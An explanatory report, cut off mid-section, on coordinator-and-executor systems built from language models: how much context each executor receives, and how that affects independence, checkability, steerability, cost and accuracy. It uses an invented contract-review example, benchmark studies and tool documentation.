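# Coordinator and executor systems built from language models: what to show each executor, and what that does to independence and control

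## How a coordinator and its executors work, and what is at stake in limiting what executors see

A coordinator and executor system is a group of language model instances in which one, the coordinator, holds the overall goal and hands parts of the work to the others, the executors. Each executor works from limited text, usually without the original request or the other executors' work, and sends back a short result. Engineers also call the coordinator an orchestrator or lead agent, and the executors subagents or workers. The system's designer must decide how much to tell each executor, which affects the quality of the work, whether several executors can give separate opinions, and whether anyone can check and correct the executors.

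### Contexts, agents and instances

A language model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents, and the model's own earlier output in the same session. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. Contexts have a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). The programmer Simon Willison, in *Subagents*, a chapter he added to his guide to coding agents in March 2026, put the usual limit at around a million tokens and noted that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. Results also get worse in long sessions before the context is full. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page for its coding tool Codex, describes how test logs and exploratory notes bury the requirements and decisions that matter.

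An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the context. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. The model can start another instance in the same way, by calling a tool whose input is text. The program puts that text in a new context and runs a model on it. When the new instance finishes, the program adds its last message to the first instance's context as the tool's result. Willison calls this dispatching "a fresh copy of itself", which is accurate about the model but could mislead readers into thinking that the new instance also receives the conversation so far.

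Such systems were already common in 2026, at least in software work. Willison (2026) listed support for executors in OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, Visual Studio Code and Cursor, among others. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code runs up to 20 executors at once by default and lets executors start their own, down to three layers. For jobs that need dozens or hundreds of agents, Anthropic offers developers a tool that moves the coordination into a script. Codex has the feature enabled by default but starts executors only when the user asks for them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with a coordinator and executors for most uses of several agents, although its *Building multi-agent systems* warns that a single agent often does as well with a fraction of the tokens. The research group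 Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) that laboratories would train models to start and coordinate instances themselves, instead of using hand-written roles. Anthropic now reports that its Claude Opus 5 model delegates so much more readily than earlier ones that Claude Code adds an instruction to hold back from delegating unless asked. These sources show that the feature is widely available, but they include no figure for how much work is done with it.

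### One cycle, from goal to merged answer

In an invented example with illustrative numbers, a manufacturer has 200 supplier contracts, and its purchasing manager wants to know which ones let the supplier end the contract with 60 days' notice or less. She gives the task to a coordinator and mentions in passing that she needs the answer because the company is about to be sold and the buyer is asking which supplies are at risk. At 10,000 tokens each, the contracts total two million tokens, about twice what one context can hold.

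The coordinator first opens three contracts to see what they look like. All three have the notice period in clause 12. The coordinator then divides the pile into 20 bundles of ten and writes 20 nearly identical briefs. (A brief is the instruction, plus any background, that the coordinator sends an executor.) In each brief, it lists ten file names and asks for every clause that lets the supplier leave at 60 days' notice or less, with the clause number, the exact wording, and a remark where the wording is unclear. The briefs do not mention the sale or clause 12.

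Each executor now reads its ten contracts in its own context, which engineers call context isolation. It searches, follows cross-references, perhaps pursues a wrong lead and backtracks, then writes a report of about 500 tokens. The 20 reports total 10,000 tokens, half a percent of the text the executors read. The coordinator compiles a list of 31 contracts for the manager from these reports.

| Stage | The manager has | The coordinator has | One executor has |
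|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Her request and the reason for it | The same conversation | Nothing yet |
| Plan | The plan, if the coordinator shows it | The conversation and three sample contracts | Nothing yet |
| Briefs | At most a line naming each task | All 20 briefs | Its own brief and standing instructions |
| Isolated work | Signs of progress | No more than before | Ten contracts and its own working |
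| Reports | Whatever the coordinator passes on | All 20 reports | Its own report |
| Merged answer | The list of 31 | The reports and its own list | No part of the list |

No party in this table has read all 200 contracts. Only the coordinator has an overview, and it has read just three of them. If an executor misreads a clause in one of the others, the coordinator doesn't have the contract text it would need to catch the error.

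### How much an executor can see

At one extreme, an executor gets little more than an instruction. Claude Code's built-in search executor, Explore, comes close because it starts without the project's instruction files, to keep it fast and cheap. Willison published a brief that Explore received after he asked Claude Code to change how his website displays edits, so that individually changed characters would stand out in a darker colour. The coordinator asked Explore to find the templates, code and styles behind the existing display, and suggested folders and keywords, but didn't mention the darker colour. Explore didn't need to know the purpose for a lookup like this one. It reported the file and line numbers of the relevant function along with the other components, and Willison found that the coordinator had all it needed to start editing.

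Further along, someone selects background for the executor. An ordinary Claude Code executor starts with standing instructions for its role, the coordinator's message, the project's instruction files, and usually a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not get the user's conversation or the files the coordinator has already opened. A decision the user made ten minutes earlier therefore reaches the executor only if the coordinator writes it into the brief or it is in the project's instruction files. In the contract review, the selected background might be the company's definition of short notice, or the fact of the sale.

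The executor that sees the most is what Anthropic calls a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. In the contract review, a fork would have the manager's remark about the sale and the three sample contracts, so it would have the same reason as the coordinator to expect the answer in clause 12.

Executors usually cannot see one another's work either. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says that executors cannot talk to one another, though the company's reference documentation describes an option that gives them a messaging tool and a list of names.

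The coordinator also sees only part of what each executor does, even when the executor is a fork. An executor's searches and intermediate results stay in its own context. Only its final message returns to the coordinator, which may shorten it further before the user reads it. With three layers of executors, a finding from the bottom layer can be written up four times before it reaches the user. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. Claude Code saves each executor's full transcript in a separate file, so a supervisor can look up much more than the coordinator reads by default.

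### Independence, checkability and steerability

Three properties are at stake in these choices. Independence is the degree to which one executor's errors fail to predict another's. Suppose two executors read the same contract, and each misses a short-notice clause one time in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it one time in a hundred. If their misses always coincide, the second reader adds nothing and the figure stays at one in ten. For the cases in between, write p for the miss rate and ρ for the correlation between the two executors' misses. The chance that both miss is then

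p² + ρp(1 − p).

At a correlation of 0.5 this comes to 5.5%, and half of the benefit of a second reader has gone.

Context isolation removes copying as one source of correlation. If the coordinator had written in its briefs that notice periods sit in clause 12, all 20 executors might have stopped there and missed the notice period in every contract that puts it in an annex. Isolation does not remove habits that the executors share because they are instances of the same model.

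Checkability is how reliably a supervisor can tell good work from bad with the evidence and effort available. A supervisor is any person or model that judges the work, such as the coordinator or the manager. The manager can check a report in a minute if it gives a clause number and the exact wording. A report that a contract has no such clause is much harder to check, because she would have to reread the contract.

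Steerability is how well a supervisor can correct, redirect or stop work that is under way. Suppose the manager decides, halfway through the job, that 90 days also counts as short notice. She can tell the coordinator, but 20 executors are already working from briefs that use 60 days, so the coordinator has to reach each one or rerun part of the job.

No single setting of visibility improves all three. Anthropic's guide recommends a fresh executor for reviewing code because it does not inherit the main conversation's "assumptions, context, or blind spots". The guide also lists what such a reviewer lacks, including the trade-offs the first agent considered and the approaches it rejected. This is practical advice, given without measurements. In the contract review, the short brief left out the guess about clause 12, which helped the executors stay independent, but it also left out the sale.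 Some supply contracts let the supplier leave at once if the customer changes owner. An executor looking for notice periods may well pass over such a clause because it is not about notice. The manager would then get a clean report, with no sign that the sale puts the contract at risk.

But a coordinator could make one omission without the other, such as by mentioning the sale and leaving out clause 12. How much an executor sees is a crude measure, because a good deal depends on which things it sees.

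### Feudal reinforcement learning

Hiding information from subordinate parts of a system predates language models. Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. They divided a maze with a hidden goal into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, with a manager for every region at every level. A manager could order the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current region, but only the lowest level moved through the maze.

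Dayan and Hinton hid information in both directions. A sub-manager did not know what task its manager had received from above, and the top level did not know how the levels below had carried out an order. A manager needed to know only whether its order had succeeded and at what cost. Under a second rule, reward hiding, a sub-manager earned a reward for fulfilling the order it was given, even if the order was a mistake, and earned nothing for reaching the higher goal by disobeying. The executor that finds every 60-day clause and ignores the change of owner is in the same position, because it has done what the brief asked.

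In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal learner was slower at first than a standard one and then became much faster, and the pattern was similar after the experimenters moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the gap means little. Their account of the costs of hiding goals has held up better. A sub-manager that knew the goal two levels up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every sub-manager had that knowledge, in the extreme each would face a problem as large as the whole, which would defeat the purpose of the hierarchy. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied the scheme to neural networks and reduced it to a rule that many coordinators still follow, in which the upper level sets the goal and the lower level works out how to reach it. The parallel with language models is limited, because Dayan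 and Hinton's sub-managers learned what an order meant from the rewards that followed it, whereas a language model reads its brief in ordinary language and can often guess at a purpose nobody mentioned.

### Factored cognition

The other origin is in AI safety research, where researchers worry about how people can train or trust a system on work too complicated for them to judge. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, proposes building the answer to a hard question from small contributions by workers "who don't know the big picture". It explains the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, which makes 10,000 at the second level. The question is what such a tree could and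 could not work out.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of a model and combining their answers. The model then learns to imitate the whole team's answers, which makes each copy a little better, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues argued that the person may be able to divide a question about a hundred-page document by looking at small parts of it as needed, without reading it all. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network, where the subquestions cover attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, a subquestion that a careless division leaves out.

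The evidence at the time was thin. Christiano and colleagues tested five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path in a graph, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The method learned them almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. They acknowledged that this doesn't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks. Later work used language models. In one test from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had the model answer each subquestion in a new context.

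Ought (2020) tried the checking half of the idea with human judges. An expert read a whole film review and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations from the review, while a second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of this argument. The system accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

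On 49 two-level arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, the best setting accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The good result depends on cut-offs that Ought chose after seeing the data. With other cut-offs, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

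Some of the mistakes came directly from the narrow view. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favour called the activists "kids" and "brats", and elsewhere the review made clear that they were adults, one of them a college graduate. Ought put the pattern in terms of probabilities. For a false claim S, a quotation q and the full text t,

P(S | q) > 0.6 while P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

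The quotation makes the claim look likely, although the full text all but rules it out. The second expert could not easily correct this impression, because the evidence against the claim was scattered through the review and the rules allowed only short quotations. The executors in the contract review could mislead the manager in the same way by accurately quoting a 60-day clause but omitting the annex that cancels it.

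## Deciding whether to divide a task, and where

Dividing a task makes some errors more likely, such as an executor quoting a 60-day clause and leaving out the annex. A single agent with both texts in its context may still overlook the annex, but the annex can't get lost in a handoff. A designer considering executors should therefore start with what a single agent would do with the whole task.

### The case for one agent

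A single agent keeps its earlier steps in context. If it learns from contract 3 that exceptions in this company's contracts are hidden in annexes, it still has that information when it reads contract 15, and nobody has to decide whether to pass it on. Anthropic's guide to multi-agent systems mentions teams that spent months on elaborate designs and then got equivalent results from one agent with better instructions. In Anthropic's own testing, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go into copies of the same background, messages between agents, and summaries at each handoff.

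Dividing a task may not save time. Epoch AI lists shorter waiting times among the benefits of running instances in parallel. According to Anthropic's guide, parallel work finishes sooner than the same work done in sequence, but a divided job often takes longer overall because it contains so much more work.

### When division pays

The guide names three situations in which several agents regularly do better than one. The first is when a subtask produces a lot of text but the rest of the job needs very little of it. For example, a customer service agent diagnosing a technical fault may look up an order and take in more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history. An executor can read the history instead and send back the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. This works best when the coordinator can specify exactly what to extract.

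Specialised tools are another reason to divide a task. An agent with more than about 20 tools starts to pick the wrong one, especially when the tools come from unrelated systems. Three executors with a dozen tools each may choose better than one agent with 40, if the coordinator sends each request to the right executor. But it is now cheaper to let one agent search for tools and load their descriptions only when it needs them, which according to Anthropic cuts token use by up to 85%.

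The remaining situation is a search that branches, and the best-known example is the research system that Anthropic described in 2025. A coordinator split a question into facets, started an executor on each, and combined their findings. According to Epoch AI, this arrangement outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Adding executors does not correct a bias they all share, though. In a passage Willison quoted from Anthropic's account, human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic improved the choice of sources by adding advice on source quality to the instructions.

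The 90.2% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens each system used. If the coordinator and its executors used several times as many, part of the gain may have come from the extra tokens and not from dividing the task.

### A comparison with equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two. They gave every system the same tools, task instructions and a matched computing budget, and changed only the model and how the agents were organised. A 2026 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more. Each model worked in five arrangements on each benchmark, for a total of 260 configurations.

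The arrangements were one agent alone; independent agents whose outputs the system joined without comparing them; a coordinator with executors, which Kim and colleagues call centralised; peers who discussed the task until they agreed; and a hybrid with a coordinator and some discussion. The table gives average success rates for one agent and the relative change for two of the other arrangements.

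| Benchmark | One agent | Coordinator and executors | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

A coordinator helped a great deal on one benchmark and hardly at all, or not at all, on the other five. Across all benchmarks and arrangements the average change was −0.3%. (The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.)

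The logs show why the extremes came out as they did. In the financial tasks, one executor took regulatory news, another took the company's filings and a third took the effect on its operations, and the coordinator combined the results. A single agent had to work through these topics one after another and covered less. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent that had to make a wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The divided system gave the recipe to one executor, although looking it up takes only a moment, and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see it. Only the executor that did the crafting had a necessary job. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast, because Kim and colleagues rate the two benchmarks as almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42 on their scale).

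An equal budget makes the comparison of structures fair, but it doesn't test whether a divided system can use a larger budget well, which designers also care about. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. So these results are weak evidence about a job like the contract review, where the material alone is twice what a context can hold. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so each configuration's result on them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

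### The 45% threshold and error amplification

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb. Once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of a task's cases, more agents tend to make things worse, because less remains to be gained while the costs of coordination stay. They derived the number from a regression, a formula that they fitted to all 260 results. If we leave out a small term for duplicated work, the formula makes the benefit of extra agents proportional to

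0.040 − 0.236 P,

where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The benefit vanishes at P = 0.17, which they convert to roughly 45%.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

The 95% interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the other coefficient fixed, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The rule depends on the coefficient of −0.236, which was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for the results coming from only six benchmarks. The coefficient that passed all their checks shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easier for every arrangement, although they call the threshold their most robust finding. On the two software benchmarks, the threshold matched the outcome in 15 of 16 combinations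 of model and benchmark. It held less well on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded at 62.9% and discussion among peers still improved on that by 5.6%.

Kim and colleagues use the tokens in the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, a measure they call error amplification. They report 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a coordinator with executors, against 1.0 for one agent. The 17.2 does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. They failed at 63.0% of tasks on average, 1.18 times the 53.4% for single agents. With a coordinator the failure rate was 53.7%, practically the same as for one agent.

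Like the independent agents, executors under a coordinator could not see one another's work, so the figures are not an argument against context isolation either. The difference was that the coordinator read the executors' outputs and could catch some errors before they reached the answer.

The full formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it predicts a little over a third of the variation among configurations held out of the fitting. A much simpler version that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, against 54% for a rule based on capability alone, but those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the formula predicts success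 rates poorly on a benchmark left out entirely, and anyone with a new task is in that situation.

### Bridge edges

The financial and Minecraft tasks differ mainly in how much their steps depend on one another. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this dependence using a graph of a task's steps. An arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one if the later action would be clearly worse without the earlier step in context. An arrow is a bridge edge if removing it breaks the graph into separate pieces.

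The agent reviews two of the supplier contracts, A and B. For contract A, it reads the notice clause (A1), reads the annex (A2) and decides whether the supplier can leave within 60 days (A3). The agent needs the clause to know which annex to open, and it needs both texts to decide, so arrows run from A1 to A2 and from both A1 and A2 to A3. These three steps form a triangle, and steps B1 to B3 for contract B form another. In a final step, M, the agent enters both decisions in the list, so arrows run from A3 and B3 to M.

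Removing the arrow from A1 to A2 leaves the two steps connected through A3, so that arrow is not a bridge. Removing the arrow from A3 to M disconnects contract A from the rest. The only bridges are the two arrows into M. Dividing the task at those arrows gives each contract to one executor and leaves the list to the coordinator. Giving all the clauses to one executor and all the annexes to another would cut through both triangles.

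Cutting at a bridge can also save tokens, because a model processes its context again at every step. If each of T steps adds c tokens, a single agent processes

cT(T − 1)/2

tokens of earlier material in total. For the seven steps above this is 21c. After the cut, each triangle costs 3c and the final step takes in two decisions for 2c, which makes 8c. On the scale of the whole review, with one step per contract, a single agent with an unlimited context would process 199 million tokens of earlier material, and 20 executors with ten contracts each would process 9 million. Yuan and colleagues prove that a cut at a known bridge never raises this cost. The proof leaves out the compression of old context, and the sum also ignores the briefs and standing instructions that each executor needs. Anthropic's figure of 3 to 10 times as many tokens is compatible with it, since that overhead comes largely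 from background that several agents need, and two contracts with different suppliers have little background in common.

Taken literally, the definition would count the contracts as indivisible if the agent began by settling what "short notice" means and both A3 and B3 depended on that step. The new step, the two decisions and M would form a ring, and an arrow in a ring is never a bridge. The practical solution is to copy the definition of short notice into every brief, so that the executors no longer depend on a shared step.

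A bigger difficulty is that the full graph isn't known until the work is over, so Yuan and colleagues' method, SAIGE, has to predict it. At each step, the agent estimates which later steps will need the current result. If it expects exactly one, and the arrow to that step looks like a bridge, the agent starts an executor for that part and waits for it to finish. Otherwise it continues alone. Executors store their results when they finish, and fetch other results only when a step needs them.

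They compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three other methods of dividing work, all limited to four agents. Each cell of the table gives the DeepSeek-V4-Pro score before the slash and the GPT-5.6 Luna score after it.

| Benchmark | One agent | Three other methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 / 77.1 | 67.5–71.5 / 69.1–73.1 | 75.5 / 75.1 |
| Writing a code repository | 48.7 / 54.1 | 41.0–47.4 / 45.4–52.3 | 49.2 / 53.3 |
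| Research reports | 51.5 / 52.8 | 48.4–54.4 / 50.9–54.2 | 55.2 / 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 / 62.3 | 52.7–65.9 / 62.8–67.2 | 71.8 / 74.4 |

On both programming benchmarks, the other methods did worse than a single agent, and SAIGE roughly matched it. On research reports and everyday tasks, SAIGE did best. This fits the idea that programming steps depend more on one another, but the difference in scoring could also explain it. The programming benchmarks score whether the software works, whereas the other two use checklists of points that an answer should cover. On the research reports, SAIGE produced nearly three times as much output as a single agent, so some of its advantage may come from covering more points.

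These results also count against a general 45% threshold. The single agent scored above 50 on research reports and everyday tasks, and dividing the tasks still helped, although a checklist score is not quite the same as a success rate. Every method used less than 1.5 times the single agent's input tokens, far below Anthropic's range.

Adding executors did not reliably improve performance. Yuan and colleagues found that performance peaked at a modest number of executors, and that letting executors start their own executors brought no consistent gain. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.72, so doubling the agents takes about 3.3 times as many turns. Agents talking to each other account for much of this. Three agents that discussed their work took 26.1 turns on average, compared with 11.4 for three that worked separately.

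### Cutting by type of work or by context

Many designers divide a task by type of work, with a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer, as a company might. Anthropic's guide advises grouping work by the context it needs instead, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, since its context already includes the reasons for the code. When Anthropic tried executors with those four roles, the executors used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

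A test outside programming supports the same conclusion. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compares a single model given the whole scenario with separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning, using a simulated Mars rover. The single model was faster, used fewer tokens and made the correct decision slightly more often, although the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Choosing a safe route depends on the terrain, the battery and the mission together, so dividing the work by speciality separates facts needed for the same decision.

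The guide's examples of good places to divide a task include research on separate regions, and the visible and server-side parts of a website once the interface between them is fixed. Testing a finished program from the outside also works as a separate job, because the tester needs only the program and the requirements. This is an exception to the advice against dividing tasks by type of work.

Executors also have little to negotiate when the task is divided cleanly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with a well-defined input and output, but have trouble working together as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

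### Folding executors back into one agent

*Building agents* (Diane Sarkis, Anthropic, 2026) describes companies that have divided too much, giving every team its own executor until the system resembles the organisation chart. Sarkis recommends moving many of these executors, along with separate planners and routers, back into one agent that loads tools and specialist instructions, which Anthropic calls skills, only when it needs them. In comparisons across several business deployments, such an agent frequently beat both a team of executors and a single agent with one very long instruction, often at lower cost.

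Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, summarises the problems the article found in large organisations. Details get lost at handoffs, teams build overlapping executors, and everyone adds rules to the shared instructions until the rules contradict one another (a "Frankenprompt"). Each team tests its own part, but nobody measures the overall result. One customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its earlier system. Cornelißen notes that the article doesn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check how typical they are.

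Part of the explanation is that models have improved. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these go out of date. In an example from AI Engineer's (2026) write-up of a conference talk, developers had added context resets to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 keep going on a job. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed the resets, but they stayed in the software, where they caused delays and sometimes threw away useful stored context. An executor added in 2025 to keep a context short may also be obsolete.

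Sarkis would keep executors where one agent performs measurably worse as its context fills, where parallel tasks need fresh contexts that the system can discard afterwards, and where one agent confuses its tools or has conflicting instructions. She also counts verification and separate permissions among executors' strengths. Both are reasons to divide a task even when one agent would do it equally well, because a second opinion still needs a fresh context.

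### The decision for the 200 contracts

For the purchasing manager's review, the decision could go as follows. The numbers are again illustrative.

1. Establish what one agent can do. Someone reads 20 contracts by hand, and a single agent then reviews the same 20. At 200,000 tokens they fit in one context. If the agent already misses clauses here, the instructions may need work before anyone adds executors.

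2. Find a reason to divide. All 200 contracts exceed the context limit, and of each contract's 10,000 tokens the final list needs perhaps 50. The contracts can also run in parallel. Tools are no reason, because every executor only has to open and search files. One agent that works in batches and saves its findings to a file remains an option if the manager can wait.

3. Look for dependencies before cutting. Most contracts stand alone, but suppose 15 of them are orders under three master agreements that set the notice period. Bundles in file-name order could separate an order from its master agreement. The coordinator should group the files by supplier, and keep each contract's clauses and annexes with the same executor.

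4. Choose the size of the bundles. Ten contracts take up 100,000 tokens, which leaves room for searching and reasoning. With one contract per executor, less irrelevant text would build up, but the system would have to repeat the brief and standing instructions 200 times. At 3,000 tokens each time, that comes to 600,000 tokens instead of 60,000.

5. Run the divided version on the 20 contracts with known answers, in two bundles, and compare missed clauses, false alarms, tokens and time with the single agent's. If the divided version is no more accurate and costs three times as much, the manager is better off with one agent working in batches. The comparison is worth repeating when a new model comes out.

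## Writing the brief: what an executor is told and what is withheld

After grouping the contracts into bundles, the coordinator writes a brief for each bundle. The brief must specify the objective, the criteria for success, the background, the tools, the limits on the work and the form of the report. If it leaves one of these open, the executor makes the choice itself and may never report it to the coordinator.

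UT Austin's course slides *Sequential subagents* describe a brief with four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. In one example, an executor has to find out why a PDF of a schedule is out of date and return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one small fix. It may search two folders but may not edit anything, and it has to stop after 12 minutes or as soon as it has one testable cause.

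A good brief can be short. The slides compare a vague brief, which asks an executor to research subagents and report "what matters", with a better one of fewer than 30 words. The better brief asks for at most five claims about the measured costs of agent teams, from official Anthropic sources, each with a link and the supporting passage. According to the slides, Anthropic found that vague briefs led executors to duplicate searches and leave gaps. A role name such as "researcher" doesn't help much, because it doesn't specify what the executor should deliver or leave alone.

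*COLLATOR* (2026), a system that assembles a team of agents for each task, uses a fixed template to give each executor the problem, its own duty and the relevant outputs of earlier executors. The template instructs the executor not to solve parts of the task outside its duty, and not to repeat earlier reasoning unless its duty is to check that reasoning. So a designer can narrow an executor's work without hiding the rest of the task. The executor can use the extra background if it needs to, but the background takes up context, and the limit holds only if the executor follows the instructions.

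### AOrchestra's four-part description of an executor

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, describe an executor by four parts:

Φ = (I, C, T, M).

The coordinator fills in four fields each time it delegates. The instruction (I) gives the objective and the criteria for success. The context (C) contains only the background that the coordinator selects. The other two fields are the set of tools (T) and the model that runs the executor (M). The coordinator can therefore give a simple lookup to a cheap model with one search tool. It can only delegate or finish, so it never opens a file or a web page itself. It learns about the work from the executors' reports, which contain a summary of the result, any files or references, and error messages.

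Ruan and colleagues print the briefs from one job, a question from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that can search and use tools. The task was to count the figures with a visible hand in a museum's set of Chinese zodiac animals. The coordinator's first brief suggested catalogue numbers from memory, but these belonged to unrelated drawings, so the second brief warned the executor not to use them. The fifth executor ran out of time, but it had noticed that the snake's hands were inside its sleeves, and the coordinator included this in the sixth brief. The system reached the correct answer, 11, after ten attempts, at a cost of about three dollars. Including earlier findings in the briefs kept later executors from repeating failed approaches. It also passed on the coordinator's guesses, and an executor that starts from a suggested answer is a poor independent check on that answer.

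### A test with three amounts of background

Ruan and colleagues then tested how much background an executor should get. On 50 GAIA tasks, they gave executors the instruction alone, with the coordinator's full history, or with background the coordinator had selected. The printed averages are 86%, 84% and 96% respectively, so selected background appears clearly better.

However, these averages don't match the printed scores for GAIA's three levels of difficulty. With the instruction alone, the level scores are 89.47% (17/19), 81.48% (22/27) and 75% (3/4), and the denominators add up to 50. The scores in the other two settings fit the same denominators, which gives the following numbers of correct answers.

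| Setting | Level 1 (19 tasks) | Level 2 (27 tasks) | Level 3 (4 tasks) | Total | Share | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 | 84% | 86% |
| Full history | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 | 84% | 84% |
| Selected background | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 | 92% | 96% |

By this count, full history and no history came out level, and selection gained four tasks over both.

Four tasks are not much to go on. Every setting used the same 50 tasks, so only the tasks on which two settings disagree can tell them apart. In the case most favourable to selection, it solved all 42 tasks that the instruction alone solved, plus four more. If the two settings were really equally good, the chance that four disagreements would all go the same way is

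2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8.

If there were more disagreements, with some in each direction, the evidence is even weaker. The 50-task sample also seems to have been lucky or easy. AOrchestra scored 100%, 88.9% and 75% on its three levels, but 88.7%, 80.2% and 61.5% on all 165 GAIA tasks.

The executor prompt that Ruan and colleagues print for GAIA includes the user's original question "for reference", and they kept the prompt the same in all three settings. So the executors given only the instruction probably still knew the overall goal. They lacked the record of earlier attempts. The test therefore has little bearing on whether an executor should know the purpose of its work, such as the sale in the contract review.

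It still seems sensible to start by selecting which background each executor gets. Ruan and colleagues say that executors without background missed clues from earlier steps, while those with the full history had to work through irrelevant text. Both explanations are plausible, but 50 tasks are not enough to establish either.

### What current tools pass on by default

The tool that starts an executor also determines part of what it sees. In Anthropic's kit for developers who build their own agents, the coordinator can pass information to a new executor only through the text of the brief, so even file paths and error messages have to go into it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a fresh executor also doesn't receive the skills the coordinator has already loaded or the coordinator's saved notes from earlier sessions. The executor can't ask the user questions either, because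 Claude Code removes that tool from every executor except a fork. If the brief is ambiguous, the executor has to guess or mention the problem in its report, although the coordinator can resume it later with a correction.

Explore doesn't load the project's instruction files, so it can also miss rules that apply to the whole project. This usually does no harm, since the coordinator still has the rules when it reads the result. But a rule about the search itself, such as ignoring a certain folder, is no use once the search is over, and Anthropic advises users to repeat it when they ask for the search.

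Claude Code now lets the coordinator start forks on its own by default. Anthropic recommends a fork when a fresh executor would need too much background to be useful, or when several executors should try different approaches from the same starting point. A fork can be cheaper for such tasks because its first request reuses text the model has already processed.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, another kit for building agents, one agent can pass the conversation to another through a "handoff". For example, a customer support agent might hand a customer over to a refund agent. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer adds a filter. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls from the history. If the first agent should stay responsible for the answer, OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends that it call the specialist as a tool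 instead, which is closer to what a coordinator does.

| | Fresh Claude Code executor | Claude Code fork | OpenAI handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation so far | No | Yes | Yes, unless a filter removes it |
| Earlier tool calls and results | No | Yes | Yes, unless a filter removes them |
| Standing instructions | Its own | The coordinator's | Its own |
| Who answers the user | The coordinator | The coordinator | The new agent |

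A developer who moves a system from one of these arrangements to another can change what every agent sees without editing a single brief.

### Systems that design or learn the boundary

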